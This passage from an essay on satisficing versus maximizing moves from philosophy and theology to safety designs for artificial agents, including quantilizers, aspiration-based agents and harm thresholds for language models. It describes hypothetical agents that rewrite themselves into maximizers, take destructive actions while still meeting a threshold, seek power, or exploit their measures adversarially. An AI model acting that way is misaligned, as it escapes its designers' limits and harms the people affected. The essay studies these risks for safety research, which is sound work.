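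Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) identifies the same difficulty in philanthropy. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives the example of a charity with $100 million, enough to treat a million people. If it waits a year, its endowment grows to $103 million and it can treat 30,000 more. In a little under fifty years it could treat four million. If a person's suffering matters equally whenever it happens, waiting another year always does more good, so a charity that always chose the better option would never treat anyone.

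Real charities can usually avoid this problem. If treating 100 people now prevents four new cases next year, spending the money at once helps 1,040,000 people, more than the 1,030,000 the charity could treat by waiting. The number of patients may also be limited. If only ten million people will ever need the treatment, the charity can afford to treat them all after about 78 years and has no reason to wait longer. That gives the maximizer a best date, but an uncomfortable one, because the charity would leave patients untreated until then.

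An agent that has to send its instructions within an hour can send only finitely many messages, so one of them is best or several tie for best. If a genie offers someone as many happy years as she can write down in an hour using ordinary digits, she should fill the hour with nines. So an agent with very large but finite computing power may never face a choice without a best option. But it could face choices that are similar in practice, where the best option is so hard to find or so far in the future that searching or waiting for it would do great harm.

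Philosophers disagree about what to do when there is no best option. Pollock thought that the owner may drink the wine once it is good enough, while Roy Sorensen holds that no choice is permissible. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, distinguish two versions of an offer to live for any finite time. If longer lives are always better but their value never exceeds some limit, a very large number of years will come close to that limit, so "pick a large number" is useful advice. If each extra year adds the same value, there is no limit to approach. They then stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and so on.

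This resembles the scalar consequentialism that Slote once considered. It ranks drinking the wine on Thursday above drinking it on Wednesday, but does not imply that the owner may drink it on Thursday.

#### Whether any threshold will do

In *God Meets Satan's Apple*, Rubio (2017) argues that two plausible principles rule out every option in such cases. The first, No Worst, forbids choosing the worst available option when there are others. The second, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that a permissible option remains permissible when we remove other options.

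Suppose the genie offers any whole number of happy years, and someone asks for a million. If we remove all the smaller numbers from the list, a million becomes the worst option, so No Worst forbids it. But if a million had been permissible on the full list, removing the smaller numbers would not have made it impermissible. So it was impermissible on the full list too, and the same argument works for every other number.

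A satisficer with a fixed threshold can reject No Worst. If a million happy years were good enough before the genie withdrew the smaller offers, they are still good enough afterward. Rubio replies that the worst option has a special defect, since every other option is better than at least one alternative. This may explain why we would criticize someone for choosing it, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

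Rubio's other objection is that a fixed threshold can fail even when the amounts are small. Suppose $77 counts as good enough, and someone with exactly $77 in the bank gives the satisficer a blank cheque. The bank can pay any fraction of a cent, but it will cancel a cheque that empties the account. The satisficer cannot get $77, so the usual fallback is to take as much as possible. But there is no largest amount below $77, so the fallback doesn't determine how much to take.

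The satisficer could repair this by also accepting anything within a cent of the limit, since nobody cares about smaller sums. But this repair doesn't work for the genie's offer, which has no limit.

#### The danger of one more step

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe an agent who ruins herself through a series of improvements. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but she will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any particular piece gives her more apple and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. If she takes every piece for that reason, she has to leave.

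Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of problem discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in the series seems justified, but the whole series leads to a far worse result than the individual choices suggested. The charity that always waits another year has the same problem. So might a powerful agent that only considers whether one more step of search would improve its plan.

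Eve can save herself by binding herself in advance to take, for example, only the first million pieces. An ordinary resolution isn't enough, because after a million pieces she would still do better to take another. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Eve can't bind herself, she may lose the Garden without having been irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and thinks that leading such agents to disaster can count against a decision rule. On either view, an agent with unlimited computing power could have a use for a threshold other than saving computation. But Eve still has no best threshold, because binding herself to take one more piece would always be better.

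### Whether a being without limits may satisfice

Philosophers of religion have asked what a being with no limits should do, usually by asking whether a perfect God could have created a world that isn't the best possible. Rowe argues in *Can God Be Free?* that if every world God could create has a better alternative, then no perfect God created a world. Several philosophers have replied that God only has to create a world that is good enough.

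In *Can God Satisfice?*, Kraay (2013) points out that Simon's reasons can't support those replies, because God has none of the limits Simon had in mind. Slote's appeal to moderation doesn't help much either, since it would be strange to praise God's moderation for choosing a far worse world when a better one would take no more effort.

Kraay adds that even if satisficing were permissible, it might not be good enough for God. Slote imagined a fountain that gives people more life and happiness the closer they stand to it, with no closest position. He thought someone could rationally stop at a certain distance, though stopping closer would be more rational. But God is supposed to be unsurpassable in rationality and goodness. This objection applies only to a perfect being. A computer that ranks every option correctly could still act permissibly without being perfect, but it would need some other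 reason to choose less than the best.

Adams (1972) offered a different kind of reason. Suppose God creates people who would not have existed in the best world, whose lives are worth living, and who are as happy as they could have been in any world. God has not wronged them or the people he might have created instead, since people who don't exist have no claim on him. Adams thought God's choice could show grace, which is love that doesn't depend on merit.

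This won't help a consequentialist, who compares how good the worlds are, not just whether anyone in them has a complaint. It wouldn't help the dispatcher anyway, because her patients exist whichever plan she chooses, and those who go without medicine would have been better off under another plan.

Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, replies to Kraay that these defences rely on motivated submaximizing instead. A God who wants the world to be as good as possible, but has no best world to create, has a good reason to settle for a very good one. Langtry, in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, similarly denies that an agent with better reason to choose one option than another should always choose the first.

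Tucker explains why an agent may stop at some point but doesn't say which point. Someone who asks the genie for a single happy year had no best option either, so the same excuse seems to apply to her. Tucker says the agent should choose an arbitrarily high value, but defining "high" requires a threshold again. As Rubio reports, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder proposed that God sets a minimum standard for worlds and picks among those that meet it. Rowe objected that for any such standard, a better God would have set a higher one.

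Tucker (2021), in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, offers a principled way to set the threshold. A human life with exactly one unit of pleasure and no pain seems bad with respect to pleasure, although it contains some of the good thing and none of the bad. Tucker explains this by saying that people ought to have a certain amount of pleasure, and that this life falls short of it. A life is fully good when it has all the goodness it ought to have, which can be less than the most possible, just as Einstein wasn't deprived of intelligence even though he could have been cleverer.

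On this view, a creature's well-being gives God a reason that requires him to make its life fully good, unless something important counts against doing so. Beyond that point, he may make its life better but doesn't have to. Tucker's standard is therefore basic satisficing, and it would still apply however much computing power increased. It is also demanding, because suffering prevents a life from being fully good. A dispatcher who followed the standard could not ignore a patient in pain just because most clinics were well supplied.

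The threshold depends on what kind of creature is living the life, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that ten days' supply might be. But the standard still needs an account of what determines how much pleasure or intelligence a human being ought to have, and Tucker allows for several. The standard also applies to each life separately. If God could always create another person with a fully good life, the standard wouldn't determine how many people he should create, and he would again have no best option.

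### A temporary allowance or a permanent standard

Someone who regards satisficing as a concession to weak agents can point to the uniform case. If the loss from each evaluation falls to a hundredth of what it was and the dispatcher keeps her old threshold of 0.8, she averages 0.899 after subtracting those losses. With the new threshold of 0.98 she would average 0.98, which is about 40 more treatments per delivery. She was right to adopt the old threshold but would now be wrong to keep it. The same is true of any fixed figure that people justify by the difficulty of computing something better.

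The opposing view is that more computing power changes the threshold for a good enough option but not the rule that sets it. However powerful an agent is, it should stop searching when further search would do more harm than good, which will often be before it has found the best option. This seems the stronger view for an agent in a changing world, since it has to wait for information and has other uses for its computing power. Its problems may also grow as fast as its ability to solve them. But this rule is less permissive than the one Slote wanted. It never lets the agent choose the worse of two finished plans when nothing else favours that plan, and it requires a more powerful agent to do better than a weaker one in the same position.

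The rule also doesn't excuse choosing a merely good enough plan when the problem is small and stays small. A computer that checks a billion plans a second can rank all 1,048,576 plans for the 20 clinics in about a millisecond. If the dispatcher has already entered what she knows about the roads and the clinics' needs, she should send the best plan.

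## Good-enough objectives for artificial agents

Choosing the top-ranked plan makes sense only if the ranking measures what matters. If the depot's software counts the medicine that reaches the 20 clinics but ignores what hospitals lose, its top-ranked plan may empty a hospital's pharmacy. Researchers who propose good-enough objectives for artificial agents mostly worry about mistakes of this kind. They aren't trying to save computation, as in the bandit problems with a threshold, and they needn't agree with Slote that a good-enough act is right even when the agent could do better without any sacrifice.

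### Four meanings of "20 is enough"

Suppose the depot lets software order antibiotics and sets a threshold of 20 crates. Option A is a local wholesaler who will certainly deliver 20. Option B is an order for the whole national reserve, which brings 1,000 crates with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Option C is another wholesaler, who will certainly deliver 25. "Satisfice on expected value" could mean any of the first four rules here:

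| Rule | A | B | C | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of at least 20 | 20 | 900 | 25 | A, B or C |
| Highest probability of reaching 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | A or C |
| Highest expected value, counting nothing above 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 | A or C |
| Expected value of exactly 20 | 20 | 900 | 25 | A |
| Ordinary maximizing | 20 | 900 | 25 | B |

The second and third rules still maximize, but with a different utility function. The second maximizes the expected value of a function that equals 1 when at least 20 crates arrive and 0 otherwise. The third maximizes the expected value of min(v, 20), where v is the number of crates. They agree here but can recommend different options when no option is certain to deliver 20 crates. Given a choice between 19 crates for certain and an even chance of 20 or none, the second rule requires the gamble, and the third requires the 19 crates.

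No utility function over numbers of crates reproduces the first rule. The rule permits both A and B, so any function that reproduced it would have to assign them equal utility. An even chance of A or nothing would then have the same expected utility as an even chance of B or nothing. But those gambles have expected values of 10 and 450, so the rule permits only the second.

The first and fourth rules permit a one-in-a-million chance of 20 million crates, because its expected value is exactly 20, even though the clinics would almost certainly get nothing. The capped rules reject that gamble, but they limit only how many crates the software seeks, not the measures it takes to secure them. No real delivery is quite certain, so software that maximizes the probability of getting 20 crates has a reason to keep raising it from 99.99 per cent to 99.999, perhaps by hiring armed guards for the truck.

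### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that follows the first rule and can rewrite its own program. Unless other agents penalize maximizers, a maximizer of some value produces at least as much of it in expectation as a satisficer would. So a satisficer below its threshold can reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. If the full strategy is complicated and self-modification is easy, this may be the simplest way to succeed. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find a very good way to forbid this step.

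Armstrong added a commenter's example to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so rewriting herself as a maximizer would meet her threshold. Armstrong noted that a satisficer who could commit to a whole strategy beforehand would act like a maximizer here without any rewriting.

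Other commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. It has no reason to avoid changing either, because becoming a maximizer would also keep it above the threshold. Another commenter objected that an agent with several thresholds could fall below some of them by maximizing one quantity. Armstrong replied that we can combine the thresholds into one by measuring how far each quantity exceeds its threshold and taking the smallest excess. The commenter still thought that an agent with thresholds for hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to neglect the things without thresholds. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about how the things people care about are related.

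A third critic wanted to define the utility function so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and by then they mostly disagreed about what "satisficer" means.

In 2015 Armstrong decided that the more serious problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The first rule permits the software to order from A, but also to do anything else beforehand, however destructive, that leaves the 20 crates alone. Software has no preference for doing the minimum unless a designer adds one, and the designer then has to define "the minimum". People picture a satisficer doing the minimum because they imagine a person who would rather go home. Simon's chooser avoids this problem by taking the first satisfactory option it finds, but which option that is depends on the order of the search.

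Armstrong argued in 2017 that some agents that don't maximize have no incentive to become maximizers. Under the fourth rule, for example, software that needs an expected value of exactly 20 would overshoot if it handed the order to a maximizer, which would choose B, with an expected value of 900. But the software might still do something extreme. If it can also order nothing, it can get an expected value of exactly 20 by choosing B with probability 1/45 and ordering nothing otherwise.

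### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more definite rule. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the orders human buyers place and how often they place them. It ranks these actions by expected value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random.

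If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) Now let h(a) be the harm that a does and the objective leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)h(a)

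A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the trusted distribution does at most ten times as much expected harm as the human buyers it imitates, and one that samples from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times as much. If human buyers order the whole national reserve once in 10,000 orders, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 orders it at most once in 1,000, while a maximizer orders it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is fairly safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

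No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected value. For the guarantee to hold whatever the hidden harm is, no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and expected value is highest when the top-ranked actions all get that maximum increase. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for choosing among a language model's answers. If no answer may become more than M times as likely as in the original model, the best policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which makes every answer above some score exactly M times as likely and drops every answer below it.

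MIRI also sees a possible answer to Armstrong's first problem, that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice. Human buyers almost never build one, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do so either.

#### How large the fraction should be

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, treats an action's true value as its stated value plus a hidden part. Whether an agent should quantilize depends on what the hidden part can be. If it can only be harm, and the only limit is that ordinary actions cause little of it on average, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If no action can cause more than a modest amount of hidden harm, the agent may as well maximize stated value and accept that loss.

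Suppose the stated values of the depot's plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a plan from the trusted distribution does hidden harm of k on average. The top fraction q has an average stated value of 1 − q/2, and its expected harm is at most k/q. The software can therefore guarantee an average of

1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest when q = √(2k). If k is 0.02, then q is 0.2. The software should pick at random among plans worth at least 0.8, and it can guarantee 0.8 on average.

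These numbers match those in the dispatcher's search, where accepting only a fraction p of plans meant losing c/p on evaluations. The quantilizer similarly risks k/q, with hidden harm in place of the loss from each evaluation. There is therefore a principled way to choose the fraction q, but it requires estimating the average harm of everything the objective leaves out, which is harder than timing an evaluation.

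Carey's remaining case is less favourable. Suppose ordinary orders do 100 units of hidden good and 99 of hidden harm on average, so that people who imitate them come out slightly ahead. The top tenth might contain all the harm and none of the good. A quantilizer could then do 990 units of hidden harm, and only plain imitation would be safe. MIRI's summary lists a similar weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games. If the software quantilizes every day for a week with q = 0.1, a sequence of seven orders can become ten million times as likely as it was among human buyers. That matters if the sequence does harm that no single order does, such as gradually draining the reserve. If each day's harm is separate and simply adds to the rest, the total is still at most ten times as large as with human buyers.

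*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to a series of choices under this kind of assumption about costs. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm and concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. Quantilizing isn't obviously easier, though, so someone who wants to save computation has little reason to choose it. The page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

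### Aiming for a range

The fourth rule has grown into a family of designs that Jobst Heitzig and others call aspiration-based. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose user specifies a range of acceptable expected totals for one or more quantities, which the agent never combines into a single score. A shopper might ask for ten oranges or apples in any combination, at no more than one euro each.

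Before it acts, the agent works out which expected totals it can reach from each situation. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, that keeps the expected total in the range, and updates the range for the next step. If its model of the environment is correct and the original range is attainable, the expected total is guaranteed to fall within that range.

Suppose the depot's software aims for 20 crates over two days. Today's supplier will deliver 10 crates or none, with equal probability, and tomorrow another supplier can provide anything from 0 to 20. The expected total can be anywhere from 5 to 25, and 20 is three quarters of the way up that range. The algorithm therefore orders three quarters of tomorrow's maximum, or 15 crates, whatever arrives today. The total will be 25 or 15, which averages 20. But a clinic that needs 20 crates will be short half the time, and the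 software could have avoided this by ordering 10 crates after a success and 20 after a failure. The basic guarantee covers only the average, though Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce such variation.

An agent can usually reach the range in many ways, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make it safer. The agent can favour actions close to those of a trusted policy, or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against maximising even these criteria, since a safety measure can also be mistaken, and prefer that the agent choose at random, with more weight on safer actions.

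Most of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. But with a single quantity, the agent has to compute both the policy that maximizes it and the policy that minimizes it to know the range between them. The agent finds the maximizing policy and doesn't use it, so it can't be settling for less because the best policy was too hard to find.

### Satisficing and power

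In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) ask whether lower standards would keep an agent from gathering power, by which they roughly mean keeping many options open. Their satisficer picks with equal probability among all outcomes that reach a threshold.

In one example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die immediately or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. With a threshold of 3, two of the six make both fruits satisfactory and death unsatisfactory, so Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are satisfactory, and he survives half the time. No assignment makes death more likely than survival. If there were 99 kinds of fruit, a satisficer would choose death only 1% of the time, averaged over all utility assignments. More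 generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

The same holds for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including maximizing and minimizing. It also holds for a quantilizer whose base distribution gives all outcomes equal probability. The proof doesn't cover a quantilizer with a base distribution drawn from human behaviour, because that distribution can favour ordinary actions regardless of their utility.

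Choosing an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Driving to a randomly chosen town still requires deliberate steering, and a Pac-Man player who pressed keys at random would soon die. The result therefore concerns agents competent enough to reach the outcomes they select.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems fail to establish the tendency towards power that arguments for an AI catastrophe need. One reason for caution is that the theorem counts ways of shuffling utilities among outcomes, but designers don't choose objectives that way. Turner and Tadepalli accept that they haven't proved anyone will build such agents, and that the result isn't worrying if an agent's aims match human interests. But the theorem undermines the hope that a threshold alone will make an agent modest.

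### Minimum standards for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, works while a model is generating an answer and needs no retraining. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. Simon's satisficer could also have a separate minimum for each value, but it didn't maximize any of them.

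The minimum harmlessness score came from an experiment in which a small language model wrote 20 answers to each of a set of prompts. A second model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or better to be harmless. With −12 as the minimum, SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness 22.3 per cent more often than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Stricter minimums reduced helpfulness, and beyond a certain point they hardly improved harmlessness.

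This shows that setting a minimum score can work better than weighting the score when people care much more about avoiding bad answers than about perfecting good ones. However, GPT-4 both helped set the minimum and judged the results. The minimum also applies to an average, so very safe continuations can offset unsafe ones. The paper leaves open whether satisficing helps when a model exploits errors in a score, the problem that motivated quantilizers.

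A maximizer with a limit on harm also tends to do as much harm as the limit allows. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) chooses answers by the score r − λc, where r is helpfulness, c is harmfulness and λ is the penalty for harm. If λ is too low, average harm exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the answers are less helpful than they need to be. The best λ puts average harm at the limit. If someone sets the limit slightly too high, the software will routinely do slightly too much harm.

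### Why the winner disappoints

Even with the right objective, a maximizer has to rely on estimates. Suppose each of the depot's plans would allow 400 treatments, but the software's estimates are typically off by 20, some too high and some too low. The highest of 10 estimates will be about 431 on average, the highest of 100 about 450, and the highest of a million about 497. The more plans the software compares, the more it overestimates the plan it picks. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

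A threshold limits how much the software overrates the plan it chooses. If it takes the first plan with an estimate of at least 430, it overrates that plan by about 39 treatments on average, however many plans remain. But this is a poor reason to satisfice, because although the depot's staff are disappointed when they expect 497 treatments and get 400, no other plan would have given them more.

The better remedy is to correct the estimates. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, typically by 20 treatments either side of 400. If both the values and the errors follow bell curves, the software should halve each estimate's distance from 400, so that 460 becomes 430. When every estimate is equally reliable, the ranking stays the same, so the software should choose the same plan but expect less from it. When some estimates are less reliable, the ranking can change. An estimate of 480 with a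 typical error of 60 should be corrected to only 408, so the software should prefer the plan it corrected to 430. If the corrections are right, the chosen plan will on average do as well as expected, and the software can keep maximizing.

The corrections are hardest to get right for extreme options, because nobody has much experience of them. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four versions of Goodhart's law, which are ways that selecting hard for a measure can separate it from what people care about. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, is essentially the optimizer's curse. The others tend to appear as optimization becomes more powerful. In the extremal version, a relationship that held for ordinary options breaks down for unusual ones, so a correction based on past deliveries doesn't help much if none of them resembled the top-ranked plan. In the adversarial version, an agent deliberately exploits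 the measure.

### Mistakes that computation doesn't remove

A designer who knows what the objective leaves out should correct the objective. If the depot realizes that its software ignores other hospitals, it can subtract their losses from the value of option B and let the software maximize. If it is unsure how much those losses matter, it can subtract their expected size. Quantilizing is for mistakes that nobody can describe well enough to correct. It requires only an estimate of how much harm ordinary actions do and a reason to think that people rarely do the worst things.

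That protection has no benefit if the objective was right. With q = 0.2 and no hidden harm, the software's plans are worth 0.9 on average, while a maximizer with enough computing power would get almost 1. On the depot's scale of 500 treatments, the difference is about 50 treatments per delivery.

A faster computer doesn't make the precaution less necessary. It reduces the cost of an evaluation, c, which was the dispatcher's reason for accepting a plan worth 0.8, but it doesn't change the hidden harm, k. It may also make maximizing more dangerous. If the software draws 100 orders from the human distribution and takes the highest-scoring one, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the order for the whole national reserve. If it draws a million, it is almost certain to find that order, and will choose it if nothing scores higher. To justify a stricter threshold, the depot would have to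 learn more about what its objective leaves out.
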